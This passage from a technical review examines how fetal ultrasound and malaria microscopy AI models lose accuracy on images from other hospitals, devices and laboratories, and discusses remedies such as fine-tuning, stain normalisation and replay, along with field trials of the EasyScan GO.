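| FetalCLIP, frozen | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| USFM, whole network | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| EfficientNetV2, whole network | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| ResNet50, whole network | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| MOFO, whole network | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| FetalCLIP, whole network | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
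| ResNet50, frozen | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

FetalCLIP, trained on about 208,000 captioned fetal images, transferred best when frozen and poorly when Barrientos and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. They think the extra training overwrote useful features. Scores on the Spanish images did not reliably predict scores on the African ones. EfficientNetV2 and USFM had almost the same recall on the Spanish images, but on the African images EfficientNetV2 lost about four points and USFM lost about one.

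The apparent lack of a drop in the best models should be discounted somewhat. The African images covered only four planes, and the team neutralised each network's scores for the two missing categories, "other" and the mother's cervix. About a third of the Spanish images are "other", and telling them apart from true planes is probably one of the harder parts of the task. The African test was therefore easier than the Spanish one, which may be why some scores rose. The two best rows are also the best of 14 combinations on the African images, and a clinic choosing a model beforehand would not have had those results. The team pooled all five countries, so the average could hide a failure in one.

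### Measuring the fetus on another hospital's images

Unlike a classifier, which only has to recognise a body part, a measuring model has to find its edges, and small differences in where people mark those edges affect the model's score.

Di Vece, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A multicentre benchmark dataset for comprehensive landmark-based fetal ultrasound biometry*, tested how one measuring model transferred between images from Barcelona, Nijmegen in the Netherlands, and London. The model marks the two ends of each measurement. Its error is the average distance between its marks and the annotator's, divided by the length between the annotator's marks. An error of 0.03 on a 60 mm femur means the marks were off by about 2 mm on average.

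A model trained in Barcelona scored 0.03 for head width on new Barcelona images, 0.08 on Dutch images and 0.38 on London images (lower is better). For the femur, it scored 0.03 in Barcelona and a useless 0.90 in London. A model trained in London scored 0.07 on Barcelona femurs, so transfer was much worse in one direction than the other. All three collections included images from GE Voluson machines, which is another reason not to rely on the manufacturer's name to predict whether a model will transfer.

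The researchers found that in the worst femur errors, the model had often marked the wrong bone in images that showed more than one. This puts both marks far from the correct points, so a few such mistakes can dominate the average error. The London images also vary widely in how large the femur appears and where it lies, which would make a model trained on more uniform images less accurate even if the ultrasound machine were the same.

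Some of the apparent shift came from a software fault. The crop settings supplied with the Dutch images were designed around the head, and they put 84.5% of the annotated points outside the grid on which the network learns to place its marks. Models trained on these images transferred very badly until the team recomputed the crops, after which the losses in accuracy were moderate. The collections also differed in which end of a measurement was labelled as the first point, and this inflated the errors until the team corrected for it.

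Annotators also place their marks differently. *BiometryNet* (2022), which introduced the model Di Vece and colleagues used, found that the Dutch marks lie on the outer edge of the skull and the Barcelona ones in the middle of the bone. Even a model that learned its task perfectly on one collection would therefore have a consistent bias on the other. Di Vece and colleagues argue that such differences are not the main cause of the losses, because the Barcelona model did better on Dutch heads, where the marking convention differed, than on London heads, where it was the same. The argument is reasonable, but the London test had only 49 head images, and the team acknowledges that settling the question would require two sets of marks on the same images.

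### A hospital model on a $1,350 probe

The most detailed account of moving a model to a cheap probe is an October 2026 preprint, *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*. Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026) trained a small network on about 800 of the Dutch images, repeating the training five times from different random starts. The network shades the fetal head in each image, and software then fits an ellipse to the shaded area and calculates its circumference. On 200 held-back Dutch images, the mean absolute error was 2.34 mm.

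They then ran the unmodified network on images from a SonoQue C3, a wireless handheld probe that costs about $1,350. At one obstetric clinic in Georgia, USA, the same sonographer scanned each woman with the probe and a hospital-grade machine on the same day, so fetal growth between scans was negligible. The mean absolute error was 16.12 mm against the head circumference in the hospital record, about 6.9 times the error on the Dutch images. The women were in the third trimester, and the average fetal head circumference was 312 mm. A head of that size grows by roughly 7 mm a week, so the error is about two weeks of growth.

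The study is very small, with 18 patients left from 32 scans. Four scans lacked a usable image or a hospital measurement. The researchers traced the skull by hand on the other 28 and found that ten tracings differed from the hospital record by at least 17%. They concluded that these records did not belong to the images and excluded them. The remaining tracings were all within 8% of the record, and this wide gap makes a mix-up plausible. But only one of the ten is marked as mislabelled in the clinic's log. Misreading the image's depth scale, which the software uses to convert pixels to millimetres, might also produce differences of this size.

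No ethics board reviewed the study. The clinic has no affiliated board, and Gao and colleagues say they did not need a formal review because the scans did not affect anyone's care. The women gave verbal consent. All the images came from one probe and one sonographer, so the results may not hold for other cheap probes or less skilled operators.

### The effect of resizing

The probe produces images 987 pixels wide and 1,424 high, but the network takes images one and a half times as wide as they are high. Any software that connects the two has to handle this mismatch, and published studies seldom explain how they did it. Gao and colleagues tried three methods with the same networks and images.

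Direct resizing, which stretches or squeezes the image to fit, squashed the heads to less than half their proper height relative to their width and gave an error of 49.45 mm. Shrinking the image evenly and filling the empty space with black gave an error of 16.59 mm. The third method used the second method's output to find the head, cropped around it and ran the network again, which gave the 16.12 mm above.

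With direct resizing, the model underestimated head size in every patient. The software restores the original proportions before measuring, so squashing the image can't by itself explain the underestimate. The network was trained on heads of normal shape and probably shaded too little of the distorted ones. Results also varied much more across the five training runs than with the best method, with a standard deviation of 12.03 mm compared with 0.62 mm.

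Gao and colleagues attribute about a third of the loss in accuracy to resizing, but by their own figures it is about 70%. The error rose by 47.11 mm, from 2.34 mm on the Dutch images to 49.45 mm with direct resizing. A resizing method that keeps the images' proportions cut it to 16.12 mm, removing 33.33 mm of the increase. The paper's figure of a third may come from dividing 16.12 by 49.45, but that is the share of the error that remains when the images are not squashed.

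A study that resized its images carelessly would therefore have reported a device gap about three times as large, and readers could not have known that the probe had not caused the increase.

### When the reference standard is noisy

The network was scored against an expert's outline of the same picture on the Dutch images, but against a measurement of a different picture, taken on another machine, on the handheld images. If the hospital measurements were off by 10 mm on average, the reported error would be 10 mm even for a model that measured every handheld image perfectly, and most readers would blame the probe or the model.

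In Georgia, hand tracings of the handheld images differed from the hospital records by 10.44 mm on average, so a model that reproduced the tracings exactly would still have had that much error against the records. When Gao and colleagues scored the unmodified model against the tracings, its error fell from 16.12 mm to 10.48 mm. This is about 4.5 times the error on the Dutch images, compared with 6.9 times when the model is scored against the records. The lower ratio is the fairer comparison because both errors are measured between outlines of the same image. Even this ratio may be somewhat high, because the Dutch images include much smaller heads from early pregnancy, on which the same percentage error is fewer millimetres.

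For ten of the patients there was also a caliper measurement that the sonographer had made on the handheld image.

| Comparison in ten patients | Same image? | Average disagreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calipers and tracing | Yes | 5.94 mm | 0.955 |
| Model and tracing | Yes | 8.07 mm | 0.926 |
| Model and calipers | Yes | 8.12 mm | 0.987 |
| Tracing and hospital record | No | 9.80 mm | 0.798 |
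| Model and hospital record | No | 12.69 mm | 0.595 |
| Calipers and hospital record | No | 14.38 mm | 0.696 |

The sonographer's measurement on the probe was further from the hospital record than the model's, even though the same person made both scans on the same day. This is surprising because Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which trained sonographers using other portable probes dated pregnancies to within one or two days of a hospital machine's estimate. Either this probe is worse or something about the clinic's measurements added noise. With ten patients, the difference between same-image and cross-machine agreement was not statistically significant.

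The reference standard doesn't fully explain the model's errors. Gao and colleagues compare their results with a published study in which two experienced sonographers measuring the same images usually agreed to within 4.9%. Of the 18 tracings, 16 were within 4.9% of the hospital record, but only 10 of the model's measurements were. So the model was less accurate than a person working from the same images.

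The tracings are a weak standard because one non-expert annotator made all of them and could see the hospital figure while doing so. This probably pulled the tracings towards that figure, so the real disagreement between the two is likely larger than 10.44 mm. Excluding the ten patients with the largest disagreements also made the hospital figures look more reliable than a clinic would find them.

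### Fine-tuning on a few local scans

Gao and colleagues tested whether local images would help. For each of the 18 patients, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on a random selection of the other patients' tracings and tested it on that patient, using five random selections at each size. The selections could include the ten excluded scans, because a tracing still correctly outlines its image when the hospital record is wrong. The fine-tuning runs used the simpler resizing method, so the starting error is slightly higher than before.

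| Local images in fine-tuning | Error against hospital record | Error against tracing | Errors above 40 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.06 mm | 9.49 mm | 5.6% |
| 2 | 18.38 mm | 11.79 mm | 10.0% |
| 4 | 17.94 mm | 10.59 mm | 7.8% |
| 8 | 16.93 mm | 9.53 mm | 6.7% |
| 16 | 15.69 mm | 9.53 mm | 4.4% |
| 27 | 16.00 mm | 8.67 mm | 3.3% |

Fine-tuning on two local images made the model worse. Its error against the tracings increased significantly, and the share of very large errors nearly doubled. The network trained on the same two heads for 600 rounds, long enough to lose some of what it had learned from 800 Dutch images. After that, the error against the hospital record fell by about 0.75 mm each time the number of local images doubled, but no amount of fine-tuning significantly improved on the unmodified model. The largest gain, 1.37 mm with 16 images, had a 95% interval from a loss of 0.51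 mm to a gain of 3.25 mm. The study could only have detected a gain of about 3 mm or more, and the researchers estimate that they would need about 60 patients to confirm one of 1.37 mm.

Their explanation is that the model had little error left to correct. That is true of its error against the hospital record, much of which no model could remove, but it is less convincing for its error against the tracings, which the fine-tuning was teaching it to copy. The unmodified model differed from the tracings by 9.49 mm, compared with 2.34 mm on the Dutch images, and fine-tuning on 27 local images reduced this only to 8.67 mm. Noise in the tracings limits how far the error could fall, since even the sonographer's calipers differed from them by 5.94 mm. Still, it seems the error could have fallen by a few millimetres, more than it did with so few images.

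The Spanish classifier needed data from only four to six women, probably because identifying a plane is a different task from measuring a head. Identifying a plane depends on large features that stay recognisable on a different machine, and the fine-tuned classifier's AUROC was already close to 1. Measuring a head to within a few millimetres depends on exactly where the network places the edge of the skull.

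### Correcting with a single number

The model's outline lay inside the sonographer's caliper ellipse in all ten patients for whom there was one. Its circumference was smaller by an average of 8.12 mm, with a standard deviation of only 3.93 mm. That average corresponds to an outline about 1.3 mm further in all the way round. The probe may have little to do with this. The model was trained on edges drawn by Dutch annotators, and the sonographer in Georgia may place the edge slightly further out.

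An error this consistent is easy to correct. For each of the ten patients, Gao and colleagues took the average difference between the caliper and model measurements in the other nine and added it to the model's measurement. The disagreement with the calipers fell from 8.12 mm to 3.49 mm, and improved in eight of the ten patients. The corrected measurements agreed with the calipers about as closely as a sonographer's measurement agrees with a repeat measurement of the same image.

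The same method worsened agreement with the hospital record. When the researchers estimated the constant from the hospital figures of the other 17 patients, the average disagreement rose from 15.74 mm to 17.43 mm. The model's estimates averaged only 3.45 mm below the record, while individual differences had a standard deviation of 20.93 mm, so there was almost no consistent error to remove. Two outlying patients distorted the constant, and adding it moved most of the other patients' estimates further from the record.

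A clinic could therefore make the model agree with its own sonographer using a few paired measurements, without retraining it. This would be useful if the software is meant to take over that person's measuring. But in these ten patients the sonographer's caliper measurements averaged 6.72 mm above the hospital record, and a model corrected to match them would have the same average difference. The researchers also thought of the correction after seeing the results, so it needs testing in new patients, preferably with a second sonographer.

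### Training on images from several hospitals

Di Vece and colleagues also trained their model on the images from Barcelona, Nijmegen and London together. The score on London femurs improved to 0.01, from 0.90 for the model trained only in Barcelona. The only femur images added to the Barcelona set were 96 from London, and a model trained on those 96 alone scored 0.02, so they account for nearly all of the improvement. On head width in London, the combined model scored 0.02 and the London-only model 0.08. The combined model was tested only at hospitals that contributed to its training, so these results don't measure how it would perform at a new one.

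*Fetal biometry and amniotic fluid volume assessment end-to-end automation using Deep Learning* describes models trained on far more local data, 172,293 Moroccan ultrasound images, along with public collections. The researchers tested the models on video clips from 172 women enrolled consecutively at four Moroccan centres. For every measurement, the models agreed with the practitioners more closely than expert sonographers agree with each other in published studies. This design is stronger than that of the still-image experiments because the researchers collected the test clips after building the models and did not pick out easy patients. The result supports collecting local images on a large scale, but it does not show how a model from a European hospital would have performed in the same four centres.

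## Malaria detection models tested on blood films from other laboratories

Malaria software has to find very small parasites in a cluttered image. In a thick film, the parasites lie among white blood cells, platelets and the debris of burst red cells. For a thin film, a technician spreads the blood in a single layer and fixes it with alcohol. The red cells stay whole with the parasites visible inside them, which makes it easier to tell the species apart than in a thick film. *Plasmodium falciparum*, which causes most malaria deaths, usually circulates in a patient's blood mainly as rings, an early form that looks like a faint loop with one or two dots of nucleus.

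Most of the models below are object detectors, which draw a box around each object, label it and give it a confidence score. Many belong to YOLO, a family of detectors that are small and fast enough to run on modest hardware.

### What varies from one laboratory to another

Technicians dilute Giemsa stain in buffered water, usually at pH 7.2. A common schedule uses a 3% solution for 45 to 60 minutes, and a faster one uses 10% for about ten minutes. Concentration, time and pH all affect the colour. The red cells and background can come out pink, green or grey, according to *Fully-automated patient-level malaria assessment on field-prepared thin blood film microscopy images* (2019). Old or badly filtered stain leaves dark grains about the size of a parasite's nucleus.

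The software in that paper finds candidate parasites by multiplying each pixel's red and blue values and dividing by the square of its green value. For example, if a purple nucleus has red, green and blue values of 120, 60 and 150, and the pink background has 220, 180 and 200, the nucleus scores 5.0 and the background 1.4. If a weaker stain leaves the nucleus at 170, 130 and 180, it scores only 1.8 and is hard to distinguish from the background. A deep network can learn a similar dependence on colour without being given a formula.

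Films also vary in thickness. A drop that is too thick leaves a dark background and parasites at several depths, so some are always out of focus. The microscope's lamp and lens affect brightness and sharpness, and a phone camera applies its own white balance and sharpening. Most laboratories read films at a magnification of 1,000, but the number of pixels across a parasite also depends on the camera and on any resizing, so parasites can appear at quite different sizes in images from two laboratories that use the same lens.

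A network can easily detect these differences. Guillon, Biga and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Generalization Capabilities of Malaria Diagnostic Models from Thin Blood Smears*, trained a network on 100 images of infected blood to guess which of two sites an image came from. It was right 95% of the time, compared with 42% for a chance-level model. Some of this accuracy may reflect differences in the patients' infections, because one site had only falciparum and the other had several species.

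### Why the smallest parasites suffer most

In *CoSWA-YOLOv12*, Issah and Mukamakuza (2026) measured objects in Rwandan thick-film images resized to 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. The median *P. falciparum* parasite was 34 pixels across, and early rings are often under 20. The median *P. malariae* parasite was 78 pixels across, and white cells and the other two species were 100 to 115.

Detectors and the people who evaluate them score a predicted box by its overlap with the box an expert drew. The score, called intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match, and the usual pass mark is 0.5. The same small error lowers the score much more for a small object than for a large one. The table assumes square boxes of the right size, shifted sideways and down by the same number of pixels.

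| Object | Width of box | Overlap when 3 pixels off | Overlap when 7 pixels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early ring | 20 pixels | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Median falciparum parasite | 34 pixels | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Median *P. malariae* parasite | 78 pixels | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| White cell | 100 pixels | 0.89 | 0.76 |

Training software also uses overlap to decide which of the detector's candidate boxes count as correct examples. Few boxes qualify for a tiny object, so the network has fewer examples to learn from. Issah and Mukamakuza changed this rule for small objects only, and the share of labelled falciparum parasites that the detector missed on held-out Rwandan images fell from 37% to 26% (recall rose from 0.63 to 0.74). The larger drop in their abstract, from 38% to 15%, comes from the validation images, which they also used to choose the final version of the model.

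The better model still missed a quarter of falciparum parasites in its own laboratory's images. It rarely confused one species with another. Instead, it classified the missed parasites as background, which is what varies most between laboratories. Slight blur can erase the thin outline of a ring-stage parasite, while a white cell three times as wide remains obvious.

### A Rwandan detector in Ghana and Nigeria

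In *Detection versus Instance Segmentation for Multi-Species Malaria Diagnosis*, Issah, Seidu and Mukamakuza (2026) trained YOLO detectors on 2,739 Rwandan thick-film images, apparently the same collection. The best detector reached an mAP@50 of 0.888 on Rwandan images.

The "50" in mAP@50 (mean average precision) refers to the overlap threshold of 0.5 that a box must meet to count as correct. To calculate average precision for one class, researchers rank the detector's boxes from most to least confident. At each correct box, they note the share of boxes so far that are correct, and then they average these shares over all the labelled objects. Suppose there are four labelled parasites, and the detector's ranked boxes are right, right, wrong and right. The shares at the three correct boxes are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the missed parasite counts as 0, so the average precision is 0.69. The mAP is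 the mean of the average precisions for all classes.

On images from Ghana (the Lacuna collection) and Nigeria (FASTMAL), the mAP of the unmodified detectors fell by more than 80%. If that is a relative fall from 0.888, the score was below 0.18, and if it means 80 percentage points, it was below 0.09. Either score is too low for the detector to be useful. The figure does not mean that the software would miss 80% of patients. mAP is calculated from individual boxes, and one patient's film may contain hundreds of parasites, so it can't be used to estimate a patient's result.

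Issah and colleagues also added a high-resolution output layer, which searches the image on a finer grid to catch small objects. It improved detection in the Rwandan images, including of falciparum rings, but worsened performance in Ghana and Nigeria. They think the layer probably overfitted to details of how the Rwandan laboratory took its pictures. A developer who compared the designs with and without the layer only on Rwandan images would have chosen the one that performed worse in the other two countries.

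A small part of the fall, perhaps 0.15 out of at least 0.7, may come from averaging over different classes. The home score averages four parasite species and white cells. *On-Device Multi-Species Malaria Detection with Uncertainty-Calibrated Slide-Level Aggregation* (2026), which seems to use the same images, lists 838 falciparum images and 1,901 with the other three species, whose parasites are larger. For the Ghanaian images, *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (2026) describes one parasite class and a white-cell class. The baseline in *CoSWA-YOLOv12* scored 0.87 on average but 0.73 on falciparum alone, so a test dominated by falciparum would give a lower score even in Rwanda.

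### Using white cells to correct the colour

Stain normalisation changes the colours of a new image to resemble those of the training images, and leaves the model alone. Issah and colleagues anchored theirs on white blood cells. White cells are a sensible reference because their nuclei take up the same purple dye as parasite nuclei, and nearly every thick film has some, even if the patient is healthy. In outline, a correction of this kind has four steps:

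1. Measure the average and the spread of each colour channel inside white cells in the training images.
2. Find the white cells in the new image and take the same measurements.
3. For every pixel in the new image, subtract the new average, multiply by the ratio of the old spread to the new one, and add the old average.
4. Run the unmodified detector on the corrected image.

Suppose the red values inside white cells average 110 with a spread of 20 in the training images, and 140 with a spread of 10 in the new image. A pixel with a red value of 150 is 10 above the new average, so it becomes 110 + 10 × 2 = 130.

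Issah and colleagues also rescaled the new images to bring their pixel scale closer to that of the training images. With these corrections, detection of white cells improved by up to 45% on the Ghanaian images. Falciparum detection partly recovered on the Nigerian images but stayed very low in both countries, and the team concluded that image correction alone is not enough.

White cells may have gained so much more for several reasons. The correction is built from white cells, so it should suit them best. It also treats every pixel alike, so it makes grains of stain more purple along with the parasites. Changing the colour also cannot restore a ring that the camera blurred away. A weakness of the second step is that the software must first find white cells in images on which it performs badly.

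*Stain Normalization of Hematology Slides using Neural Color Transfer* (2024) reports that the single reference picture from which ordinary normalisation takes its colours seldom covers every way a stain can vary. The method in that study also improved detection on samples from outside the training set, but the cells were again white blood cells.

### Whether labelling rules explain part of the fall

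Each collection has its own annotators, and a detector learns to follow the way they label. Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *MalariAI*, argue that a detector trained on incomplete labels learns to treat unlabelled cells as background. They interpret the fall in performance in Ghana and Nigeria as a sign that detectors are sensitive to how their training images were labelled, but they did not test this.

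Missing labels probably explain only a little of the drop in score. When Anzaku, Mohammed and colleagues checked the labels on 610 images of trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, for *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Deep Learning Object Detectors*, the number of labelled parasites rose from 8,697 to 9,914. If the corrected labels are right, about 12% of a perfect detector's detections would be counted as errors under the old ones. Issah and Mukamakuza found a similar fault in the Rwandan images, where some of the detector's falciparum "errors" were unlabelled objects that looked like parasites. Faults of this size would lower a score noticeably, but by nowhere near 80%.

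The size of the boxes could matter much more. Suppose Rwandan annotators draw a tight box 34 pixels wide around a falciparum parasite, while annotators elsewhere leave a margin of 8 pixels on each side, making their box 50 pixels wide. A detector that draws perfectly centred boxes of the Rwandan size has an overlap of 34² / 50² = 0.46, so every correct detection counts as a miss. The same margin around a white cell 100 pixels wide gives an overlap of 0.74, which passes. Different drawing habits could therefore explain why results for white cells recover while those for falciparum stay near zero.

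Researchers have seen milder versions of this. The software in *MalariAI* correctly located the centres of 76% of labelled cells in one collection, but only 67% of cells passed the 0.5 overlap test. These were mostly whole red cells, which are much larger than parasites. *Enhancing medical image analysis with unsupervised domain adaptation approach across microscopes* (2024) replaced conventional boxes, which often fitted their targets loosely, with tighter ones.

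Labelling can't explain all of the loss, because Issah and colleagues improved the results by changing only the images. Colour or scale must have caused some of it. Scoring each detection by the distance between the centres of the predicted and labelled boxes would show how much of the rest is due to box size, and it would need no new labels.

### Cells from one slide in both training and test sets

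Developers sometimes overestimate a model's accuracy on its original dataset, which makes any later fall on films from other laboratories look larger. A widely used malaria benchmark from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) contains 27,558 images of single red cells, half of them infected, cropped from the thin films of about 200 patients. Most developers split the cells at random into training and test sets. Because there are about 138 cells per patient, nearly every patient has cells in both sets.

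Cells from one slide share a batch of stain, a lamp setting and a focus. If most of the cells from a slide are infected, a network trained on some of them can learn the slide's tint as a sign of infection and use it to classify test cells from the same slide. This is called slide leakage. It can raise the test score, but recognising the slide won't help with a new patient.

*MalariaNet* (2026), a preprint about a detector for very small computers, compares splitting cells randomly between training and test sets with keeping each patient's cells in the same set. Accuracy was 97.1% with the random split and 95.6% with the patient-level split. The error rate rose by about half, from 2.9% to 4.4%, but the patient-level result varied by about one percentage point between repeated runs, so the gap is close to the noise. The preprint relies instead on the finding that all eight networks it compared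 did worse with the patient-level split. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if all eight were tested on the same patients, an unusually difficult group would have lowered all their scores.

Leakage had a larger effect on choices between models. With leakage, a different final layer seemed to improve accuracy on images from another site by 7.0 percentage points. When the researchers retrained both versions without leakage, the gain was 1.8 points, with a spread of 5.5 points. A developer seeking a model that transfers well could therefore pick a design whose advantage isn't real.

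In *CoSWA-YOLOv12*, Issah and Mukamakuza split the Rwandan data by image, so fields from one slide could appear in both the training and test sets. If the earlier Rwandan study did the same, its score of 0.888 is probably somewhat inflated. The inflation could be worse for *P. vivax*, which has only 174 images, possibly from few patients. Judging by the single-cell benchmark, leakage would explain only a small part of the drop in performance in Ghana and Nigeria.

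### Thin films from four sites

Guillon and colleagues didn't divide any patient's images between the training and test sets, so their baseline accuracy is more trustworthy. They trained a YOLO detector on 665 NIH images from 133 patients, then tested it on images from other NIH patients and from three hospitals, one of which (Hospital C) is in a malaria-endemic area. Staff at all four sites took the photographs with a phone attached to a microscope at 1,000× magnification. The software classifies an image as positive if it detects at least one infected red cell with a confidence above 0.5. The researchers then retrained the detector on the original images plus 671 from Hospital A.

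| Test site | Accuracy, NIH training only | Accuracy, Hospital A added | Sensitivity, before and after | Specificity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 89.2% | 90.1% | 88.8%, 90.7% | 90.0%, 89.0% |
| Hospital A | 66.2% | 92.0% | 58.5%, 92.5% | 84.1%, 90.8% |
| Hospital B | 83.8% | 83.8% | 83.6%, 83.6% | 86.7%, 86.7% |
| Hospital C | 80.7% | 84.4% | 91.4%, 93.2% | 49.3%, 58.7% |

The unmodified model missed two in five infected images at Hospital A and gave a false alarm on half the uninfected ones at Hospital C. Guillon and colleagues suggest that the model is less confident on unfamiliar images, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects real parasites. That fits the result at Hospital A, where a lower threshold might have helped, but at Hospital C a lower threshold would have added false alarms. Guillon and colleagues propose setting a separate threshold for each site but did not test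 this.

The Hospital B row is much less informative than it looks, because its specificity of 86.7% seems to rest on only three negative images. The paper lists 200 test images there, half of them positive, but that mix and the reported sensitivity and specificity can't give the reported accuracy of 83.75%. The three figures match a test on 64 images, 61 positive and 3 negative.

A small increase in errors on individual cells explains the false alarms at Hospital C. The detector wrongly flagged 0.23% of healthy red cells in the NIH images and 0.74% at Hospital C. An image contains 200 to 400 red cells, so the average rises from about 0.7 to about 2.2 wrongly flagged cells per image, and one is enough to make an image positive. The detector found only 52% of infected cells at Hospital C but still flagged 91% of infected images, because most had several infected cells. It would be more likely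 to miss infections in patients with very few parasites.

Guillon and colleagues also tried adding 5, 20, 50, 100 or 200 images from Hospital A. Sensitivity rose noticeably with 20 images and had almost levelled off by 200, when it was about as high as with all 671. Hospital A supplied about 15 images per patient, so 200 images represent roughly 13 patients if they were drawn evenly across patients. Fine-tuning the NIH model on the same 200 images also worked, and fine-tuning only its last layer gave the most consistent results.

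The added images mostly improved performance at the hospital they came from. Accuracy at Hospital C rose by less than four points, well within the variation between training runs, and specificity remained poor. A programme with many clinics might therefore need images from each of them.

### Adding new sites without forgetting old ones

If each new clinic brings its own images, developers have to update the model repeatedly. Retraining on everything means keeping every old image, which hospitals may not allow. Fine-tuning on only the newest images risks catastrophic forgetting, in which the model gets worse on the older ones. Continual learning methods aim to update a model in stages while protecting what it already does well.

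Guillon, Biga and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Field-Ready AI-based Malaria Diagnosis*, compared four of these methods on thin films from five sites, added one after another. Two methods keep no old images. Elastic weight consolidation penalises large changes to the parts of the network that mattered most for earlier sites, and learning without forgetting penalises differences between the updated network's outputs and its earlier ones. The other two store at most 125 old images per site and train on them again alongside the new ones. One picks the stored images at random, and the other picks those on which the detector was least confident.

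This table shows results for whole images, averaged over the five sites after the last update.

| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site only, no update | 65.8% | 79.1% | 52.9% | – |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 70.0% | 53.4% | 91.2% | −1.54 |
| Learning without forgetting | 75.8% | 86.7% | 63.7% | −0.75 |
| Random replay | 74.5% | 97.9% | 50.2% | −0.41 |
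| Low-confidence replay | 82.0% | 95.0% | 64.7% | −0.05 |
| Retraining on all images | 78.5% | 97.2% | 55.5% | – |

Backward transfer measures forgetting. It is the final model's accuracy at each earlier site minus its accuracy just after learning that site, averaged across those sites. A negative value means the model got worse on earlier sites. The paper gives no units, but the values are probably percentage points, because the companion measure for new sites exceeds 3, which is impossible for an accuracy expressed as a fraction. If so, the worst method lost about 1.5 points of accuracy on earlier sites, and low-confidence replay lost almost nothing.

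Accuracy is a poor way to detect forgetting here, especially for single cells, because nearly all red cells are healthy. After the last update, the model trained with elastic weight consolidation detected only 24% of infected cells, compared with 57% for the model with no update, yet their cell-level accuracies were 97.1% and 98.2%. A model could lose most of its ability to detect parasites at an old site while its accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. The researchers conclude that low-confidence replay avoids forgetting, partly because its backward transfer for cells was slightly positive, at 0.018. They do not report backward transfer for sensitivity, which would be more useful.

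Low-confidence replay also beat retraining on all the images, which the researchers had treated as the best possible case. Keeping the hardest images may give the network a better balance of examples, but the result may also be chance, because the last two sites had test images from only four and five patients and the team tried the sites in only one order. The method reduces only the number of old images a developer has to store, and the new clinic must still label its own.

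Guillon and colleagues trained three generations of the YOLO detector on data from the first site. The two newer versions did so much worse than the oldest on the other sites that the team used the oldest for the rest of the study.

### From costly microscopes to cheap ones

Rural clinics often have cheaper microscopes than the laboratories that supply training images. Compared with a magnification of 1,000, a magnification of 400 needs no immersion oil and shows about six times as much blood per picture, but with the same camera it shrinks a 34-pixel parasite to about 14 pixels. Guillon and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which a detector's mean average precision (mAP), on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 62.8 at a magnification of 1,000 to 36.7 at 400.

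They also mention two kinds of remedy. One adds penalty terms during training that push the network to treat images from both settings alike. The other is contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent matching pictures similarly and unrelated pictures differently. If a laboratory photographs the same patch of blood through a good microscope and a cheap one, the two pictures form a pair, and an expert's labels for the sharper picture can be used for both. This saves labelling, but someone has to photograph the same slides with both microscopes, and the pairs cover only that model of cheap microscope.

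*MalariaNet* reports a test of image quality alone. The researchers degraded pictures of single cells in steps to imitate a portable microscope. Their small detector lost 21.8 percentage points of accuracy between the clean pictures and the worst ones, on a task where guessing would score 50%. Only one of the other seven networks lost less, and it is about 530 times larger. The test did not vary the stain or the patients, so accuracy could fall further with a real cheap microscope in a new clinic.

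Some manufacturers sell the microscope and software as one machine, which removes most of the variation between devices. Stains and patients still vary between sites, and the EasyScan GO, an automated malaria microscope of this kind, had lower specificity when trial teams used it in new countries.

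## Field trials of automated malaria microscopes in new countries

The EasyScan GO is a slide-scanning microscope built by Motic, with malaria software developed by Intellectual Ventures' Global Good Fund. A technician prepares and stains a film of finger-prick blood as usual. The machine scans the film and reports whether the patient has malaria and, if so, which species and how many parasites. Its field trials measure accuracy per patient rather than per bounding box or cell.

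### What a clinic needs from the software

Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning (2022), in *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis*, draw on a decade of work on the EasyScan GO's software to set requirements for field use. The first is a specificity of about 90%, to limit how often clinics treat people for malaria they don't have and overlook the real cause of their fever. The second is a limit of detection of about 100 parasites per microlitre of blood, which is one parasite for every 50,000 red cells or 80 white cells. The limit of detection is the lowest density at which the software can consistently (say, 95% of the time) tell an infected patient from an uninfected one. Expert microscopists routinely achieve a limit of 50 per microlitre.

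The software must therefore examine enough blood. At the required limit of 100 parasites per microlitre, 0.05 microlitres contains five parasites on average, and the chance that it contains none is under 1%. With a tenth of that volume, the chance is 61%, and the software can't detect an infection if the imaged blood contains no parasites.

False detections are the harder problem. Delahunt and colleagues give the example of a detector with 99% precision on films with 10,000 parasites per microlitre. It makes about 100 false detections per microlitre, which hardly matters on those films, but on a film with 100 parasites per microlitre, half of its detections are false. Pooling parasites from many patients to measure accuracy can also mislead. If one patient has 50,000 parasites per microlitre and three have 300 each, software that finds every parasite in the first patient and none in the others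 has detected 98% of the parasites but only one of the four patients.

In the journal version of their paper, Delahunt, Gachuhi and Horning (2024) acknowledge that their group's software still falls short of what clinics need, despite having had more field testing than any comparable system.

### The EasyScan GO in eleven countries

Das, Vongpromek and colleagues (2022) ran the largest of those field tests, reported in *Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO*. They used the machine in 2018 and 2019 at one site each in Burkina Faso, Kenya, the Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Uganda, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Nepal, Thailand and Brazil. They enrolled patients with a current or recent fever and excluded those with severe malaria. Two expert microscopists read each slide independently, with a third reading if they disagreed. The Global Good Fund paid for the trial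 and employed some of the researchers.

The developers had fixed the threshold in advance, at a level that gave 90% specificity on slides from the places that supplied training images. None of the trial sites had supplied training images, and the developers did not use trial results to adjust the software. The sites ran an older version during the trial, but the results below come from a newer version that the team later ran on the saved images. Few malaria systems have had external validation this strict.

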